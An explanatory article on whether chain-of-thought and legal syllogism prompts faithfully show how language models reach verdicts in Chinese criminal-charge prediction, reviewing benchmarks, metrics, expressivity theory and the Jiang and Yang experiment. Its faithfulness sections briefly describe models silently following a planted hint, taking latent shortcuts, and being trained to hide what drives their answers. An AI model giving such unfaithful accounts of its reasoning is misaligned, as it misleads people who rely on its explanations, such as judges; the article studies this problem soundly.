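# Chain-of-Thought and Legal Syllogism Prompting: Do the Stated Steps Show How a Model Reaches Its Answer?

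## Step-by-step answers, legal judgment prediction and the meaning of faithfulness

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers first used it on mathematics problems and soon tried it on law. One legal variant has the model set out its reasoning as a legal syllogism, with the law as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the judgment as conclusion. Researchers have to test whether the written steps are really the reasons for the answer, as they appear to be. This matters a good deal in law, where the parties to a case expect reasons as well as a result.

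*Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) describes a Chinese theft case in which A saw B put a phone in a coat bag and took it while B was unaware. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3, prompted to use a syllogism, wrote a major premise defining theft under the Criminal Law, a minor premise restating how A took the phone, and the conclusion that A had committed theft. In a sample of 100 theft cases, the same model named the right charge 94 times when it wrote a syllogism and 92 times when it wrote no reasons at all. In most of these cases, then, the model could reach the verdict without writing out any reasoning. When it did write a syllogism, the syllogism may have produced the verdict or only accompanied it.

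### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces the verdict "theft" in the same way as every other word. The starting text is the user's prompt, which contains an instruction, the facts of the case and sometimes a few examples. Case descriptions are fairly short. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Shui, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of about 400 ChatGPT tokens for Chinese criminal cases, and about half that for a model whose tokens suit Chinese better.

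A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. It then converts the top layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion partway through the model's reasoning to see which answer it already favours. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this in *Cited but Not Consulted* at the end of each sentence of a model's legal reasoning.

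Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so written reasoning can change the answer. The prompt also stays in the input, so the model can base its answer on the facts of the case without relying on that reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to prompt for a chain of thought. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt, including their steps, and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction, typically "Let's think step by step". For example, a model might be asked how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. With either kind of prompt, the model writes that there are 8 golf balls before it writes that 4 are blue.

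A reasoning model does not need to be asked for a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the best-known early examples, write a long one before every answer because their developers trained them to. As Wang and colleagues note, these models are not obviously different in structure from the chat models they were developed from; the difference is in their training. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, in which a simple program checks the outcome and usually returns pass or fail. This reward favours any text that leads to right answers, whether or not the text describes how the model reached them, so a reasoning model's chain of thought needs testing just as a prompted one does.

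### Legal judgment prediction

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, define legal judgment prediction for criminal cases as a mapping from a set of facts F to an outcome Y = (A, C, S), where A is the applicable statutory articles, C is the charge and S is the sentence. Many studies test the prediction of only one of the three. Jiang and Yang, for example, asked for the charge.

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built CAIL2018, the standard Chinese dataset for legal judgment prediction, from 2,676,075 published criminal judgments covering 183 articles and 202 charges. One sample record lists a defendant named Hu, Article 234, a charge of intentional injury and a sentence of 12 months. The task is not quite prediction, because the facts come from the judgment and the model therefore works from the court's finished account rather than the case file as it stood before trial.

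A model's score depends heavily on the measure. Accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Precision is the share of its predictions of a given charge that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases of that charge that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The "macro" versions usually compute the figure for each charge and then average, so that a rare charge counts as much as a common one. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges cover 79.0% of cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. One of the older text classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested reached 97.6% accuracy on charges but a macro-recall of only 21.4%, a gap that arises when a program handles the common charges well and misses most of the rare ones. Papers don't all use "macro" in the same way, and the main results of Kang and colleagues average F1 over cases instead of charges.

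Prison sentences are harder to score because some wrong answers are closer than others. If the true sentence is 12 months, 13 months is a better guess than 13 years. *VERDICT* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to sort prison terms into ten intervals and treat the task as classification. Kang and colleagues instead score a predicted sentence Ŝ as exp(−3·|Ŝ − S|/S), where S is the true one. According to *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the benchmark LawBench takes the difference between the logarithms of the two terms (each in months, plus one), divides it by log 216 and subtracts the result from 1. If a model gives Hu 18 months where the court gave 12, the exponential score is 0.22 and the LawBench score is 0.93, so sentencing results can't be compared across papers without checking which formula each one uses.

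Shui and colleagues compare open questions, where the model must name the charge itself, with multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists candidate charges. In both cases, their software matches the model's answer to the most similar of 112 official charge names, so the score depends partly on that matching.

Four English-language datasets come up often in tests of legal reasoning:

- The European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) task asks which articles of the European Convention the Court found violated, given the facts; *Processing Long Legal Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022) separates it from a sister task about violations that were only alleged.
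- SCOTUS asks for the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion, from fourteen issue areas such as criminal procedure and civil rights.
- CaseHOLD, which Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) present in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, has over 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each asking which of five statements gives the holding of a cited case, roughly the legal rule that the case stands for.
- *ContractNLI* (2021) pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 assertions, for instance that the receiving party may not reveal that negotiations took place, and asks whether the contract supports the assertion, contradicts it or does not mention it.

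*LexGLUE* (2021) includes the ECHR, SCOTUS and CaseHOLD tasks. Only in the ECHR task must a model predict a court's decision from the facts. In the SCOTUS task it identifies what a case is about, and CaseHOLD tests how well it reads a legal text.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

A predicted judgment is correct if it matches what the court decided. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating plausibility and faithfulness. It describes a system with an add-on component that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each decision. These explanations will sound right because they imitate people's, but nothing ties them to how the system decided.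 The paper also gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, since the judge has no reason to distrust it.

Two errors that Jiang and Yang report show how one of these properties can be present without another. In a robbery case, GPT-3 reached the right verdict but cited Article 266 of the Criminal Law instead of Article 263, which covers robbery. A Chinese criminal lawyer would spot the mistake, but the text doesn't show whether the article number affected the verdict. In a negligent-injury case, the model's major premise was that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and its verdict was wrong. Jiang and Yang blame the premise, though they did not test this. If they are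 right, the explanation was faithful even though it misstated the law, because the model did use the stated premise to reach its verdict.

A model can cite a real and appropriate authority even when its verdict does not depend on that authority. Checking citations would not catch this failure, which Sadhu and colleagues distinguish from the more familiar one of inventing a case.

A panel of lawyers cannot determine whether explanations are faithful by grading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users does not establish faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking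 highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also call for a graded scale of faithfulness, arguing that any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. The useful question for a court or law firm is how faithful a model's explanations are on a particular kind of case.

### Four conditions, one of them disputed

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that also surveys 1,000 papers on chain of thought, breaks faithfulness into four conditions. It starts from causal abstraction, a simplified causal model that keeps the factors that mattered and drops the rest, so a faithful chain of thought need not report every internal operation. Its running example is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model finds the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds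 the three sides to get 30 cm.

*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the answer. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant.

*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may work through Pythagoras as before but answer 32 without mentioning the hint. In that case the hint caused the answer, even though the steps appear to explain it.

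*Completeness* means that the reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. The silent use of the hint fails this condition too.

*Soundness* means that the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as valid logic or, in a legal setting, conformity with the law.

A single chain of thought can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a model might miscalculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then, two lines later, add 13 instead without noting the change. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of relevance, completeness and soundness. The chain may still meet the dependence condition, because working out the hypotenuse, even wrongly, can help the model reach its conclusion.

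Soundness fits least well among the four conditions. The same paper calls it "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then describes all four conditions as jointly necessary, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. The argument for keeping soundness is that people get more use out of a model whose actual process is sound and readable. That is true, but it is a reason to want such a model, not a way to test its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, hold that a method must be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that judging it by what the model *should* have done slides back towards plausibility. In the negligent-injury case, if the false premise did cause the verdict, a strict soundness condition would reject the one explanation that shows a lawyer what went wrong. Relevance, dependence and completeness seem better suited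 to defining faithfulness, with soundness as a separate virtue of the reasoning itself. The two are easy to confuse in law because a well-formed syllogism makes its soundness easy to see.

People also rationalise, so one might object that this holds models to a higher standard than people. Barez and colleagues reply that we can cross-examine people against documents, that training can push a model to hide what drives its answers, and that we are allowed to inspect the inside of a model in ways we are not allowed to inspect a person. The first reply is not very strong in law, where a reader can check a model's citations about as easily as a judge's. The third is better, because if we can find out what produced a verdict, it is reasonable to expect whoever relies on the model to do so.

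### Two routes from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the problem into a small causal diagram:

```
prompt (P) ───► reasoning (C) ───► answer (A)
    │                                  ▲
    └────────── direct path ───────────┘
```

A chain of thought is faithful when the information in the prompt that bears on the answer affects it through the reasoning. If that information affects the answer directly instead, the reasoning can look fine, and even match the answer, without having produced it. Jia and colleagues derive three requirements from this picture.

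The reasoning C is *sufficient* if it leaves little doubt about the answer A, meaning that the conditional entropy H(A | C) is low. The syllogism about the stolen phone is clearly sufficient, since anyone who reads the two premises will guess the conclusion.

The reasoning is *complete* if, once it is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. The syllogism in the phone case did not mention that A surrendered to the police or that B wrote a letter expressing understanding. Neither fact should affect the charge. If deleting the letter from the prompt changed the charge but not the syllogism, the letter would be affecting the answer through the direct path. A model that answered "theft" in every case would meet this requirement trivially, because its answer would not depend on the prompt. This is one reason no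 single requirement is enough.

The reasoning is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. This concept largely overlaps with causal relevance and dependence. Testing it requires altering the reasoning, for example by replacing the definition of theft with that of another crime, and checking whether the verdict changes. Reading transcripts alone can't establish it.

How much the answer depends on the direct path probably varies with the task. Barez and colleagues discuss some researchers' view that on hard enough problems the written steps are part of the computation, because the model cannot reach the answer without them. In the theft cases, by contrast, the model got 92 out of 100 right without writing any steps.

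## How writing out steps changes a model's answer

GPT-3 reached two more correct verdicts in 100 theft cases when it wrote a syllogism. Written steps can help far more on math problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when it answered at once and 56.9% when it wrote out steps first.

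### The two original prompts

Wei and colleagues started from ordinary few-shot prompts, whose examples give answers without steps. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the ordinary answer is only "The answer is 11." They added the steps before that sentence: Roger starts with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with the same new question, about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. For their experiments, they wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five math benchmarks.

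*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) got much of the gain without any examples. The method runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer should begin, so that the model carries on from those words. The second prompt repeats the first, adds the reasoning the model wrote, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and the software takes the first number as the answer.

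With this method, the accuracy of the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. When given eight worked examples, the same model reached 93.0% and 48.7%.

Both methods were meant to improve models' answers. Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought can indicate how a model might have reached its answer, but they called interpretability "just a side effect" and left open how to characterise the computation behind an answer.

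### Written text as working memory

Suppose a model has to evaluate (7 + 5) × 3 − 4. It can write "32" straight away, or it can work down to it:

```
(7 + 5) × 3 − 4
= 12 × 3 − 4
= 36 − 4
= 32
```

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A transformer with five layers carries out five successive rounds of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question is. To write "32" directly, it has to fit the addition, multiplication and subtraction into those five rounds, and each operation needs the result of the one before. To write the second line, it only has to add 7 and 5 and copy the rest. Once it has written "12", it can use all five layers again to multiply that by 3.

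Later tokens can also draw on the hidden states the model computed at earlier positions, through attention, the part of each layer that combines information across positions. But attention at layer four, for example, can only use what layer three produced, at the current position or an earlier one. A partial result that exists only in hidden states therefore moves up at least one layer each time the model uses it, and after the top layer the model can't compute with it any further. If the model writes the result down as a token, the result enters again at the first layer and can pass through the whole model again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

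### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Feng and colleagues proved a version of this for arithmetic expressions like the one above. They let the numbers wrap around at a prime p, as hours do on a clock, so that every number is a single token. They also assume that the numbers inside the model have a precision of about log n bits for an input of length n. Under these conditions, for any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is some length n at which no transformer with L layers and hidden states of at most Q(n) numbers can solve the task by answering directly. If the model writes out the steps, five layers with five attention units each and hidden states of a fixed size are enough for any length. They also proved both results for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough if the model writes out the steps.

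The negative half of the result depends on an unproved assumption about logic circuits, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including "majority" gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A transformer that answers directly is essentially such a circuit, because it has a fixed number of layers. NC¹ allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, but limits each gate to two inputs. Most researchers believe that some NC¹ problems lie outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open even the weaker claim that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

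How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for four cases:

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing that needs more than logarithmic memory |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, and nothing that needs memory beyond a fixed multiple of n |
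| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. One example is a program that tracks five objects through a long series of swaps. Under the same kind of assumption as before, a transformer that answers directly cannot simulate every such machine.

The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, and together the tokens serve as the memory. To retrieve the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, the transformer adds up all the recorded movements, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads the symbol it wrote there.

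Merrill and Sabharwal also assume precision of about log n bits, and their positive results need an idealised form of attention and a slightly non-standard way of normalising the hidden states. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models with a constant number of bits of precision, which can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Very short chains seem to add little. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a softmax transformer (the kind in practical use) with log-n precision can still solve only problems in TC⁰ even with about log n steps. For a case description of 400 tokens, log n (in base 2) is about 9, though these results concern growth with input length rather than any single length.

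These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, it did find them for four tasks, including arithmetic. Transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions solved the tasks and also handled longer inputs. General-purpose models were less reliable in 2022. The accuracy of the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K when it wrote steps, and Wei and colleagues found that small models produced fluent but illogical reasoning.

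The theorems don't require the steps to be in words, either. A looped transformer runs its layers repeatedly on its own hidden states without writing anything in between. According to research summarised in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. The theory shows that serial computation is valuable, and writing readable text is one way for a model to do it.

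### The content of the steps or the extra tokens

If extra computation were the whole explanation, meaningless text might help as much as reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation for the problem. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, which keeps any benefit from worked examples that remind the model of relevant knowledge but stops the reasoning from affecting the answer. In a third version, the model wrote only an equation. These are the results for LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters:

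| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS (mostly easier word problems) | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

In the coin task, the model must work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Only reasoning before the answer helped on this task, and dots had no effect on any of the three tasks.

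Writing only an equation helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, and one error suggests why. In the problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. When LaMDA could write only an equation, it wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6, apparently mixing in the 20 minutes that each half lasted. When it reasoned in words, it first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and then reached the correct total of 9. The words helped it set up the arithmetic as well as do it.

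Filler can make newer models more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots or counting placed between the question and the answer. On a task that requires adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers suppressed its usual reasoning.

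Filler dots placed before the question did not help. This fits how these models process text. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so computation at the dots can't use a question that comes after them.

Filler dots give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they carry no partial result back to the first layer, so the number of successive rounds of computation stays the same. That may be enough for looking up two facts side by side, but not for a long calculation in which each line needs the one before. The gains from filler are also much smaller than the 30 to 60 points that Kojima and colleagues got from written steps, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

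Models do not automatically learn to use filler, such as a string of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes models trained on a mixture of filler sequences and written steps that varied with the problem. At two problem lengths, filler did not raise their accuracy above the baseline. One model got over 95% right at a shorter length, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

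Part of an apparent gain can also come from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues first measured a rise from 12.7% without steps to 54.8% with them. A score of 12.7% is well below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no. When they ended both versions of the prompt with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same change cut the gain on a coin-flip task from 79 points to 34. It made little difference on MultiArith, where steps still raised the score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

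The wording of the instruction matters too, mostly because only some wordings get the model to write steps. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without one. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7% and "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, but "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. The style of worked examples has a smaller effect. When three people independently wrote examples for LaMDA, its scores on GSM8K ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%. A deliberately terse set gave 11.1%, compared with 6.5% without steps.

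### Where written steps help

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which analyzes published results and reports new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, finds that writing out steps improves answers greatly in mathematics and logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, including law, models did almost equally well with and without steps unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, which a dedicated symbolic solver did even better.

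This is roughly what one would expect if the main benefit is serial computation. Even in arithmetic, writing out steps helps little when a problem needs only one operation. On such problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps, and GPT-3 dropped from 90.9% without them to 88.8% with them.

Written steps can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In the tests by Kojima and colleagues, the step-by-step instruction lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model correctly chose a child's room when it answered without steps, but when it wrote them out, it made the sensible further inference that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and so chose the house.

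Charging decisions in ordinary criminal cases look more like these everyday questions than like long arithmetic, and an instruction to reason step by step lowered accuracy on Chinese criminal cases. Written steps might help more with calculating a criminal sentence that depends on several adjustments. Reasoning models should gain less from the instruction on any task, because they write a chain of thought without it.

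### What a gain in accuracy establishes

A gain in accuracy sets a minimum for how often writing out steps changes a model's answer. When text-davinci-002 gained 61 percentage points on MultiArith, its answer must have changed on at least 61% of the problems. The written steps themselves seem to be the cause, because reasoning placed after the answer failed to help, even though that version of the prompt contained the same worked examples. For the theft cases, the same calculation gives a minimum of only two changed verdicts in 100. The true number could be higher, because corrections and new errors cancel out in the accuracy figure.

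A change in the model's answer is evidence that the written steps had some effect, but it doesn't show that they describe the model's computation. Filler text can improve answers without describing anything. Reasoning that affects an answer can still leave out part of how the model reached it, which Barez and colleagues call a latent shortcut.

An answer from LaMDA shows how hard it is to tell from the text how a model reached its answer. In the question, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming, another third go to eat, and the model has to say how many are left. LaMDA wrote that 12 swim and 12 eat, then correctly answered 12 without writing out the subtraction 36 − 12 − 12. Wei and colleagues classed the answer as correct by chance, which would mean that the model just repeated the last number. But it could have produced the same text by doing the subtraction without writing it down.

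## Legal syllogism prompting

Legal syllogism prompting tells a model to state the law first, then the facts, then the judgment, whereas the instruction "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify what the steps should be. Jiang and Yang, who proposed legal syllogism prompting in 2023, report that it produces more correct verdicts and better explanations than the step-by-step instruction.

### The syllogism in judging

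A syllogism applies a general rule to a particular case. In the classic example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. According to *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025), the Roman jurist Ulpian was the first to apply this pattern to law, as rule, fact and conclusion. A criminal judgment fits it like this:

```
Major premise (law):     whoever does P commits crime Q
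Minor premise (facts):   A did P
Conclusion (judgment):   A committed crime Q
```

Deng, Pei and colleagues, in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, give the example of a defendant who ran up an overdraft of 18,060 yuan on a credit card and did not repay it. The major premise is Article 196 of the Chinese Criminal Law, which classes a malicious overdraft of a relatively large amount as credit card fraud. The minor premise sorts the facts under four elements of a crime: who acted, their state of mind, the protected interest they harmed, and what happened. A legally responsible person knew of the overdraft, refused to repay it and so harmed the bank's property. The conclusion is that the defendant committed credit card fraud. Deng and colleagues write that judges routinely break down the parties' arguments in this way, which helps to keep their decisions consistent.

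Choosing the premises of a legal syllogism is harder than drawing the conclusion from them. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone, so a judge has to settle that before using either definition as a major premise. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that arriving at the premises, by interpreting the law and reconstructing the facts, is more critical than the deduction, but they leave open whether a model can arrive at them.

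### The prompt

The template has three parts:

1. One sentence defines the major premise, minor premise and conclusion of a legal syllogism.
2. The description of the facts follows, after the word "Case".
3. The last line is "Let us use legal syllogism to think and output the judgment".

The last line serves the same purpose as "Let's think step by step". The prompt contains no statute, worked example or list of crimes, so the model has to supply the law from its training. It usually answers with three labelled passages, and a simple program extracts the charge from the last one.

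The major premise comes first, so the model picks a law before it writes anything about the facts. A judge can try one article, go back to the evidence and try another, but the model has to choose in its hidden states while it processes the case description. The written syllogism starts from that choice, so it doesn't record why the model picked robbery, for example, and not theft, even if the model then bases its verdict entirely on the major premise.

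### A robbery case under three prompts

Jiang and Yang illustrate the method with a case in which A and B quarrelled, A kicked B to the ground, and A then used coercion to take B's phone, worth 840 yuan. Jiang and Yang gave the case to a GPT-3 model with a plain prompt, which asks only for the judgment, and with the two prompts that ask for reasoning.

| Prompt | Reasoning the model wrote | Verdict |
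|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Theft and assault |
| Step by step | A kicked B to the ground. A took B's phone, worth 840 yuan. | Theft and assault |
| Legal syllogism | The law punishes robbery with three to ten years in prison. A kicked B to the ground and used coercion to take the phone, worth 840 yuan. | Robbery |

Robbery is, roughly, taking property by violence or threats, so force and taking are two elements of a single crime. The step-by-step answer labels the two acts separately and leaves out the coercion, the one detail in the case description that connects the force to the taking. The syllogism begins with a crime that includes both acts, and its minor premise keeps the coercion and combines the acts.

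The step-by-step reasoning probably did not cause the mistake, since the model made the same one when it wrote no reasoning. The syllogism prompt did change the verdict. The full experiment can measure how often this happens.

### The experiment

Jiang and Yang first tried the plain prompt on a CAIL2018 test set of about 35,000 cases, using the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. The model was right in about 30% of them. Most of the errors were inaccurate charge names. For example, the model answered "drunk driving" when the charge under Chinese law is "dangerous driving", which also covers overloading a vehicle.

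They then picked eight common charges on which, they write, the plain prompt already did well, and drew 100 cases at random for each, 800 in all. They gave the model no list of charges, partly because listing more than a hundred names would make every prompt longer and more expensive. Listing only the eight would have given the model hints, which can raise accuracy considerably. When Shui and colleagues turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, GPT-4's accuracy without examples rose from 55.2% to 63.9%.

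These are the results for text-davinci-003, in percent:

| Charge | Plain | Step by step | Syllogism | Syllogism minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 61 | 64 | 75 | +14 |
| Negligent serious injury | 7 | 12 | 15 | +8 |
| Murder | 58 | 56 | 64 | +6 |
| Robbery | 41 | 34 | 45 | +4 |
| Fraud | 67 | 63 | 70 | +3 |
| Rape | 92 | 79 | 95 | +3 |
| Theft | 92 | 82 | 94 | +2 |
| Intentional injury | 94 | 89 | 91 | −3 |
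| **All 800 cases, as published** | **64.5** | **58.75** | **68.5** | **+4** |

The syllogism prompt was the most accurate overall, and the step-by-step prompt was less accurate than asking for the verdict alone. According to the paper's text, the syllogism improved accuracy on all eight charges, but the paper's table shows a fall from 94% to 91% on intentional injury. The published totals also differ slightly from the averages of the eight rows, which are 64.0% for the verdict alone, 59.9% for the step-by-step prompt and 68.6% for the syllogism. The totals and averages should match, because each charge has 100 cases.

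With the syllogism prompt, the model got only four more robbery cases right in 100, and it still failed on more than half of them. The case of the stolen phone therefore shows what the prompt can do, but it isn't a typical result.

On an older model, text-davinci-002, the step-by-step prompt scored highest, at about 49%, compared with 40% for the syllogism prompt and 13% for the plain prompt. Jiang and Yang treat these figures as unreliable because the model's output was unstable. With the syllogism prompt, it sometimes wrote hundreds of irrelevant tokens about appeals or trial staff and could reach its length limit before it named a charge. The lower score may therefore reflect unfinished answers more than bad legal reasoning. Four other GPT-3 models could not do the task, so only the results from text-davinci-003 support the method.

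### How strong the result is

The gain over the plain prompt is 32 cases out of 800, and chance could produce a difference of that size. If the two prompts had been run on separate random samples of 800 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.645 × 0.355 / 800 + 0.685 × 0.315 / 800) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The gain of 4 points is then about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. (The averages of the eight rows give a gain of 4.6 points, or just under 2 standard errors.) The gain of almost 10 points over the step-by-step prompt is about 4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck.

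But both prompts were run on the *same* cases, and this calculation ignores that. Some cases are easy under either prompt and some are hard under both, and neither kind helps to tell the prompts apart. A paired test looks only at the cases where one prompt succeeds and the other fails. If b is the number that only the syllogism gets right and c the number that only the plain prompt gets right, the test statistic is

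z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The published totals show that b − c is 32, but they do not give b + c. If the prompts disagreed in this way on 100 cases, the split would be 66 to 34 and z would be 3.2, which is strong evidence. If they disagreed on 300, the split would be 166 to 134 and z would be about 1.8. The same model will tend to fail on the same cases under both prompts, so the paired z is probably higher than 1.7, but Jiang and Yang do not report the counts needed to calculate it.

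The choice of charges also limits the result. CAIL2018 has 202 charges, and the experiment used eight, mostly crimes that the model could already name. The method might help more on the untested charges, if it prompts the model to recall a statute that it would otherwise overlook. It might also do harm there, because a model that doesn't know an offence has to invent the major premise. The eight charges were meant to be ones on which the model did well with plain prompting, but it scored 41% on robbery and 7% on negligent serious injury.

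Some of the gain may also come from naming the offence correctly rather than from better reasoning. A model that starts by reciting the Criminal Law is likely to write down the offence's official name, which it can then copy into its conclusion. Wrong names caused most of the errors in the first trial, so even a small effect of this kind could account for 32 cases. It would resemble the format effects that Kojima and colleagues found in yes-or-no questions.

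### Selectivity and sensitivity

Jiang and Yang offer two explanations for the syllogism's advantage over step-by-step reasoning. The first is that it selects the facts that matter for the decision. In the case of the phone taken from a coat bag, the step-by-step answer included A's surrender and B's letter of understanding, which the syllogism left out. The step-by-step answer then gave the verdict as guilty of "theft and surrender", although surrendering is not a crime. According to Jiang and Yang, the major premise filters the facts, since the minor premise contains only those that relate to the law just stated.

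The second is sensitivity, the ability to tell charges apart. In a fraud case, A deceived B about the prospects for some village land, had B transfer 500,000 yuan from a company account and used the money to repay a loan. The step-by-step answer classed these three acts as separate crimes: fraud, accepting bribes and misappropriation of public funds. The syllogism answer classed them as parts of one fraud, much as it joined the kick and the taking in the robbery case.

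Both explanations fit the examples, but Jiang and Yang picked the examples themselves and did not count how often either effect occurred. One could easily count how many of the step-by-step errors add a second charge, and how many of those errors disappear with syllogism prompting.

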